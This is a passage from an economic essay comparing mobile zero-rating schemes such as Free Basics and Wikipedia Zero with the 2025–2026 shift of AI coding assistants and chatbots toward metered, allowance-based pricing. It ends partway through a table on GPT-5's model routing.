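Saenz de Miera Berglind (2016), in *The Effect of Zero-Rating on Mobile Broadband Demand*, compared 16 countries in 2012 and 2014 to see whether data traffic grew more where operators had introduced zero-rating. After controlling for price, income, population density and competition between network technologies, he reported that zero-rating raised demand by 0.12%, with a larger effect in poorer countries. He valued the gain to consumers at $8.77 billion.

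A rise of 0.12% seems too small to be worth so much. In such a regression, a coefficient of 0.12 would mean a rise of about 13%, so the percentage may be a mistake. Either way, the evidence is thin. The study compares two periods in 16 countries, which gives only 16 changes from which to separate the effects of several factors. Twelve of the countries are European, and only Guinea and South Africa are in Africa, where people most need a cheap way online. The study also measures traffic, which can rise without new users if people already online spend more time on the free apps.

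South African data suggest that people use an app more when its data is free. Researchers at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) collected the data through an app on several hundred phones, which tested connection speeds and recorded how much data other apps used. According to CITP's *How Does Zero-Rating Affect Mobile Data Usage?*, Cell C customers used about 7 MB of WhatsApp a month on the mobile network before the company made it free in November 2014, and about 22 MB afterwards. When MTN exempted Twitter for three months in 2014, its average Twitter user reached as much as 40 MB a day, compared with about 10 MB during most other periods.

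The Cell C customers' WhatsApp use over Wi-Fi also rose, more than sevenfold. Cell C had never charged for Wi-Fi, so the price can't directly explain that rise. People may have got into the habit of using WhatsApp, or had more friends to message because the app was free for them too. Or WhatsApp may have been spreading across the country at the time. One of the researchers said use of exempt apps also grew on networks that still charged for them, which fits either explanation. The researchers called their results preliminary, and the phones belonged to people who had chosen to install a speed test.

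In September 2015 Cell C replaced free WhatsApp with an R5 bundle of up to 1 GB of WhatsApp data over 30 days. Four years later Vodacom still charged R10 for 15 MB that worked on any site, about 130 times as much per MB. Such prices give poor customers a strong reason to do everything they can inside one app.

### What people got for free

Singh, Nanda and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Analysis of Facebook's Free Basics Program*, tested Free Basics by putting their own websites on it. They found 200 to 450 services across Bangladesh, Pakistan and South Africa, most of them offered in only one country, with 100 to 150 added in nine months. Facebook's comments on the researchers' sites were strictly technical, which weakens the suspicion that it used the approval process to keep out content it disliked, though the researchers submitted only a few sites.

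Free Basics gave users fewer sites than a paid connection, and those sites loaded data at between a quarter and a twelfth of the speed of their paid counterparts. The traffic was slower because it took a longer route through Facebook's servers and because Facebook, the phone companies or both limited its speed.

One of the researchers' sites, a simple news page called Bugle News, had 49,200 visitors from more than 45 countries in about four months. Some used basic phones and others used expensive ones, so Free Basics reached poor people but also many who could probably have paid.

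For *Zero-rating in emerging mobile markets*, Gebhart (2016) interviewed 25 mobile phone users in Ghana in 2015. Few seemed interested in free services. Only five had ever used Free Basics or Wikipedia Zero, and nobody had chosen a network because of them. Offers that doubled the data people bought mattered much more, perhaps because customers could use that data anywhere. Some didn't understand how to open the free services or feared that the phone company would charge them anyway, and Wikipedia Zero had stopped working for up to a month at a time. Nobody confused Facebook with the internet, unlike some respondents to the Nigerian and Indonesian survey. The sample was small and included several people who worked in technology, so it can't show how common these experiences were.

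Mozilla paid for nearly 80 focus groups in India, Myanmar, Peru, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa. The groups discussed whether people had come online through free services, except in India, where the regulator had banned zero-rating. The researchers concluded that people had not. Participants treated the services as one of many ways to save money, along with owning several SIM cards or, in Kenya, waiting for a bus with Wi-Fi. Mozilla campaigns against zero-rating, but outside research institutes ran the groups, and their conclusion agrees with most of A4AI's results.

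Poor participants in Peru and Rwanda, and rural ones in Myanmar, were exceptions and did much of their browsing on zero-rated sites. A4AI also found that Peru had the highest share of zero-rating users who had first gone online through a free service, at 22%. The people who gain most from a free service may thus be those who rarely use the rest of the internet. In Myanmar, participants who knew they were on a limited service, for example because photos were missing, were more likely to use the full internet as well.

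### India's ban, Europe's rules and deciding case by case

Facebook had launched its service in India in February 2015 with Reliance Communications, a separate company from Reliance Jio. When the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India asked the public whether phone companies should be allowed to charge different prices for different content, Facebook urged its users to write in support of Free Basics. The regulator complained that their messages did not answer its questions. On February 8, 2016, it banned data prices that depend on the content, with an exception for emergencies, and Facebook withdrew Free Basics in India three days later.

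Hoskins says the regulator acted mainly to protect an open network that treats all content equally, but objects that the ban also took away a possible benefit for millions of poor people. The ban still let companies give away data that worked on every site, and Jio began doing so seven months later. The ban therefore neither prevented nor caused the huge rise in internet use that followed. In a country without a rich new competitor like Jio, poor people might have had nothing to replace Free Basics.

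Hoskins would rather judge each offer by the market it enters. He would bar phone companies from zero-rating if they operate in highly concentrated markets, exempt their own services, have exclusive deals or belong to global groups, though in most of these cases he would make an exception for the smallest competitor. He is more open to local or public-interest services that any phone company can exempt. Of the four countries he studies, he finds the case for zero-rating strongest in South Africa, where data was expensive and few people used Wi-Fi, and weakest in Brazil, where data was more affordable.

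Hoskins's tests for benefit are harder to apply than his tests for harm to competition, which are fairly clear because regulators know market shares and can see who owns an exempt app. If a government program for getting people online is weak, zero-rating could fill a gap or give the government an excuse to do less. High data prices also don't prove that a free app would bring people online, since many people who are offline lack a phone that can run it. Hoskins prefers Colombia's approach of subsidizing data and handsets for people on welfare, and sees zero-rating as a temporary substitute.

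The European Union at first judged zero-rating case by case, but later moved close to India's position. Its 2015 regulation requires internet providers to treat all traffic equally, though regulators initially allowed some zero-rating. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Telenor's plans in Hungary, which blocked or slowed other apps once customers had used their allowance while the exempt apps kept working. In 2021, in cases about Vodafone and Telekom in Germany, it held that exempting chosen apps for commercial reasons is unequal treatment. European regulators rewrote their guidelines to match in 2022. Phone companies can still vary prices in ways that don't depend on the app, for example by making all data cheaper at weekends. Most Europeans were already online, so these rules deprived fewer people of free first access to the internet than a similar rule might in Rwanda.

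### What became of the free services

The Wikimedia Foundation ended Wikipedia Zero in 2018. Engadget's *Wikipedia ends no-cost mobile access for developing countries* (2018) reported that participation had dropped sharply since 2016 and that data had become cheaper. The foundation also blamed low awareness of Wikipedia outside North America and Europe, according to BetaNews' *Freely accessible Wikipedia Zero is no more* (2018).

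The Outline reported that Free Basics had quietly disappeared from some countries, including Bolivia and Papua New Guinea, while Facebook launched or expanded it in others, such as Cameroon and Sudan. In May 2020 Facebook began testing a successor, Discover, with four phone companies in Peru. Zeevi (2020), writing for Facebook, said it let people browse any website, without video or audio, using a small daily balance of free data. The balance in Peru was about 10 MB. The Web Foundation, which had criticized Free Basics and advised Facebook on changing it, welcomed the trial in *Facebook launches ‘Discover’ to provide free data* (2020).

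In the Philippines, Discover replaced Free Basics entirely. Researchers from the University of California, Irvine, and the University of the Philippines tested it there in 2020, and Rest of World reported their findings in *How Facebook Discover replicated many of Free Basics’ mistakes*. Facebook's parent company, Meta, later closed the division responsible for these projects, according to Techdirt's *Facebook Backs Away From Broadband After Years Of Clumsy Global Controversy*, but the services continued. *Ncell launches Facebook basic mode and Discover* (Dinesh, 2025) reports that the Nepalese phone company Ncell introduced these two services in July 2024. Although Discover removed the list of approved sites, Facebook kept an advantage, because customers with no data can see text and pictures on Facebook but only text on other websites.

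### One free service or cheap access to everything

A4AI asked all its survey respondents which limit they would accept in return for free data. About 48% chose unlimited use of the whole internet for a short time, 33% chose a small amount of data for any site, and 18% chose unlimited use of a few sites. The question was hypothetical, and respondents already knew what the wider internet offered, but their behavior was consistent with these answers. Among people who took up a paid plan after using a free service, 34% said their main reason was to reach sites or apps that the free service left out, which was the most common answer.

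Exempting WhatsApp from data charges leads people to use WhatsApp more and lets those who buy data save it for other things, but it doesn't make a job site any cheaper for someone with no money. Cheap data for everything, such as Jio's, lowers the cost of every site, and the evidence that it brings people online is much stronger. The comparison is uneven, though, because Jio gave its customers far more data than a free messaging app uses.

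A fairer comparison uses equal amounts of data. Cell C's customers used about 22 MB of free WhatsApp a month, and that much open data would load about 11 web pages. Someone who mainly wants to stay in touch with family is better off with free WhatsApp, which works all month however many messages they send, but someone looking for work may get more from the 11 pages. Open data lets customers make that choice themselves, although they have to ration it.

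## Coding assistants move from flat fees to metering, 2025–2026

Since 2025, the makers of AI coding assistants have moved toward pricing in which a monthly fee covers the cheap features and users pay by the token for much of what the strongest models do. Phone companies did something similar when they exempted WhatsApp from data charges but kept charging for other data. A coding assistant can suggest the next line while a programmer types, answer questions about a program, or work as an agent that edits files and runs tests by itself. Agents disrupted the old pricing because their tasks use far more tokens than a conversation does.

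### From requests to tokens

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI. Its $20 monthly plan used to include 500 requests to outside models, and a request to one of Anthropic's Sonnet models counted as two, according to a company blog post that Willison (2025) quoted. On June 16, 2025, Cursor replaced the 500 requests with $20 worth of use at API prices. It also gave subscribers unlimited use of Auto, a setting that chooses the model for them (*Clarifying June 16 Pro Changes*).

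Cursor's move to metering changed little for ordinary requests. The old plan allowed 250 Sonnet requests, and Cursor estimated that $20 on the new plan would buy about 225 requests to Sonnet 4, or 650 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. But the hardest requests had come to cost roughly ten times as much as others. A typical Sonnet request cost about nine cents on the new plan, so someone who sent only requests ten times as expensive would run out after about 22 instead of 250.

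In a forum post, Cursor (2025) apologized for explaining the change badly and offered refunds for unexpected charges between June 16 and July 4. One subscriber replied that they had never come near the old limit of 500 requests, but had believed the new plan was unlimited and carelessly let their requests grow very large. People who complain on a forum aren't typical customers, but anyone who thought extra usage was free would behave this way.

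Anthropic had trouble with subscribers who left Claude Code, its coding agent, running day and night. They paid a flat fee for an allowance that renewed every five hours, and in July 2025 the company announced weekly limits as well. In a statement that Willison quoted, it said one subscriber had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the model on a $200 plan. In an email to subscribers, which a reader posted in Hacker News' *Claude Code weekly rate limits*, it also blamed people who shared accounts or resold access.

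From August 28, one weekly limit covered all models and another covered Claude Opus 4 alone. Anthropic expected subscribers to get 40 to 80 hours of Sonnet 4 a week, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic will set new weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers starting August* (2025). That covers most people's working hours but is less than half of the 168 hours a week that an unattended agent can run. The limits therefore constrained unattended agents, while nearly everyone else still paid nothing extra for additional use.

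OpenAI used to charge for its coding agent, Codex, by the message. It began counting tokens instead on April 2, 2026, for individual subscribers, small businesses and new large customers, and on April 23 for existing large customers, including universities, according to *How Much Does Codex Cost?* (2026). Individual subscribers still paid a fixed fee for an allowance, but a long task now used up more of it than a short one.

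Also on April 2, OpenAI offered companies a seat with no monthly fee and no usage limit, billed by the token. It described the offer in *Codex now offers pay-as-you-go pricing for teams* (2026) as a way for small groups to run a trial, and gave new users $100 in credits. This resembles what AT&T's Frederick Fish wanted for the telephone, a low price to join and a charge for use. The number of people using Codex in companies had grown sixfold since January, before the new seats existed. On June 24 OpenAI stopped selling the seats on its Business plan, which smaller companies use.

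GitHub's change to Copilot went further for individuals. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, kept its monthly fees at $10 and $39 for individuals and $19 and $39 per seat for companies. From June 1, 2026, each fee bought credits worth the same amount, which users spent at each model's API prices. Suggestions that appear while a programmer types remained unmetered. GitHub also ended the old plan's fallback, which let subscribers who had used up their requests continue with a cheaper model. Users who run out of credits must now buy more or wait for the next month, whereas the Berkeley subjects could always return to a free, slow connection.

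Foley (2026), in *GitHub Copilot to Move to Usage-Based Pricing in June*, reported an analyst's warning that companies would find usage-based costs hard to predict and control. To address this, GitHub showed customers a trial bill in May, let each company pool its staff's credits, and let administrators set budgets. Pooling moves the cross-subsidy between light and heavy users inside the company. Ten employees with $19 in credits each share $190, so if nine of them use $5 each, the tenth can use $145 at no extra charge.

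Microsoft scheduled a smaller change for December 1, 2026, to Copilot Business, the assistant in its office software, which is a different product from GitHub's. New licenses bought through resellers would have usage-based billing on by default, with an adjustable spending limit of 4,000 credits per user per month. Frontier's *Microsoft Makes Metered AI Default-On for New CSP Copilot Business Sales* (2026) reports that existing licenses are unchanged. The fixed fee still covers everyday work such as summaries and drafts, and the meter applies to long-running agents and specialized models. AOL also changed its customers' plan unless they objected, but it moved them from metered to flat-rate pricing.

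### What $10 of credits buys

Suppose a subscriber has a $10 plan with $10 of credits and uses a model that costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. During one session, the agent reads 600,000 tokens and writes 60,000. The input costs $6 and the output $3, so the session uses $9 of the month's $10 in credits.

Caching lowers the bill. If 90% of the input is cached at the usual tenth of the price, and storing it costs nothing extra, the input costs $1.14 and the session $4.14. Output isn't discounted and now makes up almost three-quarters of the cost, so the best way to save more is to have the model write less or to use a cheaper model.

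| Model's price per million tokens | Session without caching | Sessions for $10 | Session with 90% of input cached | Sessions for $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 input, $50 output | $9.00 | 1 | $4.14 | 2 |
| $5 input, $25 output | $4.50 | 2 | $2.07 | 4 |
| $0.10 input, $0.50 output | $0.09 | 111 | $0.04 | 241 |

The top row uses Claude Fable 5's rates at launch, the middle row uses half those rates, and the bottom row uses the price of the small Claude Haiku 5.5. The table uses the same number of tokens for every model, but a weak model may need several tries, which would bring the total above nine cents, or may fail altogether.

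Metering would hardly affect someone who only asks questions. Even at the top rates, the 75-word question from the first section would cost about two cents, so $10 would pay for roughly 475 similar questions.

Because the credits are worth exactly the fee, a subscriber who uses them all gets no discount on API prices. One who uses half pays twice the metered price for that half, though the fee also covers unlimited typing suggestions. The plan works much like a prepaid data bundle. For a user who expects to run out, each credit has a shadow price from the first day, so it makes sense to treat it as money. The large price gaps between models also give that user a strong reason to save the best one for hard problems.

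### Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6.2 Astra

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its strongest public model at the time, on June 9, 2026. It included the model in its paid subscriptions but planned to remove it after June 22 and charge for it through usage credits at API rates. *为什么AI服务订阅制，注定会走向消亡？* ("Why AI subscriptions are bound to die out," 2026), an essay from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark, presented this as a preview of the whole industry's future. Fable cost twice as much through the API as Claude Opus 4.8, the previous flagship, and used up a subscriber's allowance about twice as fast.

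On June 12 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw the model, so subscribers had it for three days instead of two weeks. Access returned on July 1. Anthropic then let subscribers on all paid plans use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable until July 7. Hours before that deadline, it extended the date to July 12 (Android Authority, *Claude Fable 5 promotion extended after backlash over early cutoff*, 2026), and later to July 19.

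On July 20, Fable became a permanent part of the Max plans, which cost $100 and $200 a month, and of premium seats for teams. Subscribers on the $20 Pro plan and standard team seats had to use paid credits, and got a one-time $100 credit to ease the change. At the cached price in the example above, $100 pays for about 24 sessions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion* (2026) let subscribers spend the credit on any model.

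Anthropic's original reason for metering Fable was a shortage of computing power. It wanted to see how much people used the model before promising to keep it cheap, according to Willison (2026). Willison argues that competition made the plan untenable, because few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without Anthropic's best model when OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol, which he considered to be in the same class. Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) reported that OpenAI's $20 Plus plan included Sol. Competition explains only part of the outcome, since Anthropic still left Fable out of its own $20 plan.

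The same rules apply to Fable 5.2, the current version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*. Subscribers on Max and the newer Ultra plan can use up to half of their weekly allowance on it, then pay with credits or switch to another model. Pro subscribers still pay from the first token.

Metering may be cheaper for occasional users. At Fable 5.2's rates of $8 and $40, the example session costs about $3.31 with caching. A Pro subscriber would have to run about 24 sessions a month before the credits cost $80, the difference between the Pro and Max fees. Someone who wants four sessions a month pays about $13 and would never have paid $80. Without credits, that person would need an API account to use Fable. The high flat fee suits people who run an agent every day.

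OpenAI limits how much subscribers can use its strongest model. Plus subscribers can use GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, in Codex and in Work, a similar agent for office tasks. OpenAI estimates that their allowance covers 5 to 45 messages to Astra every five hours, or 350 to 3,000 to GPT-6 Luna, its small model. One message to Astra uses about as much of the allowance as 70 messages to Luna. Subscribers may reach a weekly limit first. GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest version, has been available in the same two products since November 17.

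An allowance also lets a company change the effective price while keeping the fee the same. In late November OpenAI said it had undercounted the use of its GPT-6.2 models since their launch and had corrected the mistake. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Admits GPT-6.2 Billing Error* that subscribers would reach their limits 40% faster with Astra and 25% faster with Sol, the cheaper model. If each Astra task now uses 40% more of the allowance, the same fee buys 29% fewer tasks. OpenAI gave every paid account a one-time reset to make up for the change. A customer on metered pricing would have seen such a change as a higher price per token.

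### How much heavy users get for a flat fee

SemiAnalysis, a research firm, bought every subscription tier from Anthropic and OpenAI, ran long coding tasks on each until it reached the weekly limit, and calculated what the same tokens would have cost through the API. GeekPark gives the results by month.

| Plan | Monthly fee | Most use possible, at API prices | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Pro | $20 | about $400 | 20 |
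| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | about $700 | 35 |
| Claude Max, top level | $200 | about $8,000 | 40 |
| ChatGPT Pro, top level | $200 | about $14,000 | 70 |

Very few subscribers use their whole allowance every week, so typical discounts are smaller than these maximums. The mathematicians' proof project described earlier used its subscriptions heavily and got a discount of a little over eleven times.

For both companies, the $200 plan allowed 20 times as much use as the $20 plan for ten times the fee, which alone doubles the ratio. GeekPark argues that the ratio rises with the fee partly because expensive plans attract the heaviest users, as a badly priced insurance policy attracts the worst risks. That may well be true of customers, but the table isn't evidence for it, because all the usage in it was SemiAnalysis's own.

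Whether a provider loses money on a subscriber depends on what it costs to serve the tokens. If serving them costs a tenth of the API price, a ChatGPT Pro subscriber who reaches every limit costs OpenAI $1,400 a month, for a loss of $1,200. A Plus subscriber who uses $50 worth of tokens costs $5 and leaves $15, so 80 such subscribers are needed to cover the loss on one heavy user. OpenAI avoids a loss on the heavy user only if serving costs less than about 1.4% of the API price.

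API prices probably overstate the cost of long agent sessions, where most of the input is text the model has already read. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (Lu, Lin et al., 2026) reports timings for a small model on a laptop's graphics chip. After the chip had processed a text of 65,536 tokens once, processing it again took 1/237 of the time. Providers generally charge a tenth of the normal input price for text the model has already read. OpenAI charges a twentieth for GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that providers charging a tenth have plenty of room to lower the price. However, the ratio will be different in a data center that serves many customers at once, and the saving doesn't apply to output tokens.

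A small share of subscribers accounts for the most extreme usage. Anthropic expected its 2025 weekly limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers, and Cursor said the vast majority of its subscribers never used up their $20. Heavy users aren't unusually common on AI plans, since almost a tenth of capped subscribers went over the limit on the American broadband network that Nevo and colleagues studied. But heavy AI users can go much further beyond what their fee covers. Half of the households that went over their broadband cap paid $51 or less in extra charges, whereas an AI subscriber can get usage worth up to 70 times the fee.

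GeekPark's explanation is that Netflix can charge by the month because a person has only 24 hours a day to watch. The same limit protected AOL, whose members had to sit at the computer, and still protects companies that sell ordinary chat. An agent can work with nobody at the screen, and one person can run several at once. This is a strong argument against unlimited plans, which have mostly disappeared, but a weaker one against plans with an allowance, because a weekly limit again caps what any one customer can cost.

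Anthropic has also tried to price use by people differently from use by programs. From April 4, 2026, it stopped subscribers from using their allowance in third-party agent software such as OpenClaw. In May it announced that its own tools for running Claude from automated scripts would move to separate credits at API rates on June 15, while people typing requests into Claude Code would stay on the flat rate.

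A tariff that charges the heaviest users less has to raise the revenue elsewhere. Lu and colleagues simulated a rule that lowers the price of old text in a long session the longer the model keeps it. The rule cut the bill for the most expensive 1% of sessions by 31 to 42% but raised the cost of the median session.

### Plans that became more generous

As companies added metering, some also loosened the limits on their flat-rate plans. Anthropic raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50% for a period that ran into July 2026. OpenAI removed its five-hour limits after it released GPT-5.6. According to Android Authority's *Bad news* (2026), OpenAI restored them in August for Plus subscribers, but not Pro subscribers, to manage its computing power.

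On September 29 OpenAI introduced a Pro plan at $500 a month and told $200 subscribers that their allowance would shrink. A month later it canceled the cut and doubled the allowance for Codex and Work on the $100 and $500 plans, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). The $20 Plus allowance did not change (*About ChatGPT Pro tiers*). Like Anthropic's decision on Fable, the increase benefited people who pay at least $100 a month.

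Smaller companies compete on flat plans too. TokenPlans' *Changelog* (2026) tracks fixed-price coding subscriptions from 31 providers. It recorded 112 changes between early August and September 20, and classed 66 as better for customers, 12 as worse and 34 as neutral. The count gives an added model the same weight as a bigger allowance, includes many tiny providers, and began two months after Copilot's change. Still, it suggests that flat plans are not disappearing, although the promise that a fixed fee covers any amount of work by any model mostly has.

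### Who changed their behavior

Solid evidence on how users responded is scarce. OpenAI and GitHub announced their changes before or as they took effect, so the announcements contain no data on who left or cut back. Students, hobbyists and small firms have the most reason to leave or use less, because they pay their own bills and lost Copilot's free fallback. To measure the response, a researcher would need to follow the same users before and after the changes, as McManus and colleagues did with broadband customers.

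Copilot's timetable might allow a comparison, because monthly subscribers moved to credits on June 1 while annual subscribers stayed on the old plan until it expired. The two groups differ in other ways, though. People who pay for a year in advance are probably heavier users, and GitHub also made the strong models use up annual subscribers' remaining requests faster. Company customers would be a poor test from June to August, when GitHub gave them extra credits ($30 instead of $19 on the cheaper plan and $70 instead of $39 on the other), so many of them would have felt no limit until September.

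People rushed to use Fable before its deadlines. Willison wrote that many had been losing sleep to get the most out of the model before Anthropic withdrew it, and GeekPark advised its readers to run expensive long tasks while their subscriptions still covered them. South African families similarly rushed to use their monthly data in its last few days. Such a rush raises use above normal before a price change, which exaggerates the fall afterwards.

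Large companies mostly changed how they control spending. Uber's chief technology officer told staff in a memo that the company had used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, according to a report in The Information cited by GeekPark. When a firm pays by the token, its employees face a marginal price of zero, as they would on a flat rate, until the firm sets a limit. If it sets a budget for each person, the firm decides who gets more, rather than the AI company. OpenAI, Microsoft and GitHub now give administrators tools to manage these budgets. OpenAI estimates that Codex costs an average of $100 to $200 per developer per month, which is five to ten times the price of a Business seat.

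An employee's AI budget can therefore matter more to them than the AI company's price. An employee limited to $50 a month may use a weaker model than a freelancer with a $100 subscription, even if the employee's company spends millions. Firms could also respond by hiring fewer contractors or by sending routine work to cheap models, including ones they run themselves. Uber's case shows only that a large firm can badly misjudge its spending.

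### Paying for reasoning the user can't see

Metering also affects how much computation the seller chooses to do. Feng and Stiller tested this with 106 programming tasks and five deployments, which differed in the model used or in whether its reasoning mode was on. For each task, the system generated either one answer or eight and delivered the first that passed its tests, or nothing if none passed. They measured how often the delivered answer was right, how long it took and what it cost.

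For the three deployments with published prices, the researchers calculated how many attempts would earn the suppliers the most under a per-token charge and under a fixed price per request. When the model company and the cloud company running the model shared revenue, metering led to eight attempts in both deployments of Alibaba's Qwen3.8, while the fixed price led to one in nearly every run. Neither pricing method would have earned the suppliers enough to offer the third deployment, an older Qwen model.

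Bills grew much faster than costs. When tasks were run one at a time, making eight attempts at each task instead of one multiplied the metered bill by about eight but the cost of running them by only 1.3 to 2, because a chip can generate several answers together.

Users may or may not gain from them. In one run without the reasoning mode, eight attempts instead of one produced 19 more correct answers among the 106 tasks, but also eight more wrong ones that had slipped through the tests. Feng and Stiller calculated how much a correct answer has to be worth, in dollars, for the extra attempts to pay off:

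*v* = 0.10 + 0.42*d* + 2.97*h*

Here *d* is the loss from a wrong answer and *h* is the cost of an hour's wait. Suppose a wrong answer costs the user $1. If the job runs overnight and nobody is waiting, metering gives the better outcome when a correct answer is worth more than 52 cents. If waiting costs $20 an hour, the threshold rises to about $60. Users with that waiting cost would buy the metered service once a correct answer was worth about $31, so between $31 and $60 they would pay for attempts that cost more than they are worth.

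How the model company pays the cloud also matters. If it paid a fixed fee per request instead of a share of revenue, metering led to no service, because one attempt brought in less than the fee and eight attempts cost the cloud more than the fee covered. Charging users a fixed price still supported one attempt.

In Feng and Stiller's study, the fixed price applies to each request, whereas subscribers also decide how many requests to make. OpenAI charges its business customers a fixed price per message in chat, where a message to GPT-6.2 Sol costs 10 credits whether the user asks for medium or extra-high reasoning effort. In Codex, the same model costs 250 credits per million output tokens, so longer reasoning raises the bill. By the study's logic, OpenAI has a reason to do too little reasoning in chat and too much in Codex. Yet in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it advertised the GPT-6.2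 models as needing fewer output tokens for better results, probably because it is competing for customers who watch their bills.

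## Which models free and paying chatbot users get

Most AI users never see a token price. They use a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude or Meta AI, either free or for a flat monthly fee. The companies control how much of their strongest models each user gets mostly through usage limits and default settings, instead of charging by use.

### What each plan includes

Free users of ChatGPT get GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* in early December 2026. They can send unlimited everyday text messages, but file uploads, image creation and data analysis have separate limits. A Think button lets Luna spend longer on a hard question but doesn't switch users to a stronger model. In October, OpenAI announced that free users would move to GPT-6 Luna, but the FAQ still listed GPT-5.6 Luna two months later.

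ChatGPT Go, which OpenAI launched worldwide at $8 a month in the US, uses the same small model as the free plan. At launch, it offered ten times as many messages. Since August 2026 free users have had unlimited text messages too, so the fee now mainly buys more uploads, images and data analysis, and a longer memory, according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go?*.

The $20 Plus plan is the cheapest way to get a stronger model. Its subscribers chat with GPT-6 Sol and can set how long it thinks, though not to the highest level, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* as of the end of October. They can use the strongest model, Astra, only in Codex, the coding agent, and Work, the agent for office tasks. Using Astra in chat requires a Pro plan, which costs $100 a month or more.

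Anthropic instead gives free users limited use of a larger model. Anthropic's *Choosing the right Claude model* says the free plan includes Haiku and Sonnet, its small and middle-sized models, and that paid plans add Opus and allow more use. In June 2026, new free users started on Sonnet by default, according to Engadget's *Claude AI*. This approach suits someone with a few hard questions a week, while someone who asks easy questions all day is better served by OpenAI's.

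In spring 2026 Google's plans offered different amounts of access to the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Subscribers got 30, 100 or 500 prompts a day, depending on their plan, while Google promised free users only "basic access". Thurrott's *Google Details Gemini Usage Limits for Free and Paid Users* reported an earlier limit of five prompts a day for free users on the Pro model of the time. In summer 2026 Google changed how it measures use on all its plans, so these counts no longer apply.

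| | Free | Cheapest paid plan | About $20 a month | $100 a month or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, late 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna, unlimited text | Go, $8: same model, more use of tools | GPT-6 Sol in chat, Astra in Codex and Work | Astra in chat too, with limits |
| Claude, late 2026 | Sonnet and Haiku, with limits | None below $20 | Adds Opus; Fable only with paid credits | Fable for up to half the weekly allowance |
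| Gemini, spring 2026 | "Basic access" to 3.1 Pro | 30 prompts a day | 100 prompts a day | 500 prompts a day |
| Meta AI, June 2026 | Free service | Plans from $7.99 in testing | Top plan in testing, $19.99 | $199.99 agent plan under consideration |

### Price cuts and advertising

Google cut its top AI plan from $250 to $200 a month in May 2026 and its cheapest from $7.99 to $4.99 in June. PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026) linked the cuts to slowing subscriber growth and reported that OpenAI was also considering large cuts. Meta, which had always relied on advertising, began testing its first paid AI plans in May.

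A price cut like Google's lowers the flat fee but doesn't change the cost of another prompt, which is still nothing until the subscriber reaches the daily limit. It should therefore attract new subscribers without making existing ones use more. It also expands access to strong models more than a similar cut to ChatGPT Go would, because Google's cheapest plan included a fixed number of prompts to a strong model and Go includes none.

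ChatGPT shows advertisements below its answers to users of the Free and Go plans, except in conversations about sensitive subjects such as health, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026). Advertisers therefore pay part of the cost of free use, and subscribers or investors pay the rest. OpenAI also trains its models on free users' conversations unless they opt out.

Advertising can pay for a small model far more easily than for a large one. A person who sends 1,000 75-word questions a month and gets 300-word answers would cost about 21 cents at the API prices of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and about $17 at those of Claude Fable 5.2. These figures are based on Anthropic's prices rather than OpenAI's costs, and they leave out the cost of rereading earlier messages in a long conversation. But an 80-fold gap would explain why a company can offer unlimited free chat with its smallest model and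 not with its best.

### Limits, fallbacks and routing

People who expect to reach a message limit have to ration their use of the strong model. According to Zenken's *ChatGPT Usage Limits* (2026), free ChatGPT users in March 2026 had ten messages every five hours and one message a day to the reasoning model of the time. Plus subscribers had 3,000 reasoning messages a week, or more than 400 a day. A free user had to save the daily reasoning message for the most important question, while a subscriber had no reason to ration.

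How often a usage limit resets also matters. In August, OpenAI brought back five-hour limits for Plus subscribers of Codex and Work. An OpenAI employee said many of them were casual or new users who used up their weekly allowance by accident and were then confused, Android Authority reported. A five-hour limit spreads the allowance over the week, much as Jio's daily gigabyte did for mobile data in India, and also stops people from doing a week's work in one sitting.

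Some plans move users to a weaker model when they reach a limit. In June 2026, OpenAI let Plus and Go users send 160 messages to GPT-5.5 every three hours, then switched them to a mini version until the limit reset. Subscribers on the $200 plan who use up their weekly limit on GPT-6 Pro, the version of Astra in chat, drop to an older model at a medium level of thinking. OpenAI has also tried this with agents. *Luna Reserve in Codex and ChatGPT Work* describes how selected Plus and Pro subscribers can keep using Luna after their regular allowance runs out.

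A fallback to a weaker model keeps people connected, like the free slow line in the Berkeley experiment. The Berkeley subjects could see how fast their line was, but chatbot users may not notice when a weaker model answers them. Anthropic avoids this problem with Fable, because subscribers who reach the limit have to choose what to do next.

With routing, the chatbot estimates how hard each question is and sends it to a quick model or to one that reasons for longer. Routing can save money without hurting the user, because a stronger model adds little on easy questions. It can also give strong models to people who would never have looked for them in a menu. But a company that charges a fixed fee saves money every time it sends a question to the cheaper model, and the user can't easily tell whether the stronger model would have given a better answer. In Feng and Stiller's model of reasoning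 under a fixed price, described in the section on coding assistants, sellers have the same reason to use too little computation.

By late 2026, users on ChatGPT's personal plans mostly chose for themselves when the model should reason at length. Plus and Pro subscribers set the amount of thinking with a slider, and free users pressed Think. The workplace plans kept automatic reasoning, which Enterprise administrators could control.

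### When GPT-5 chose the model for the user

OpenAI introduced its router with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, which created a natural experiment. Until then, people had to select a reasoning model, one that works through a problem before it answers, if they wanted to use it. Afterwards, ChatGPT could switch to reasoning by itself. On August 10, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported on X how the share of people using reasoning models each day had changed.

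| | Before GPT-5 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Free users | Under 1% | 7% |
| Plus subscribers | 7% | 24% |

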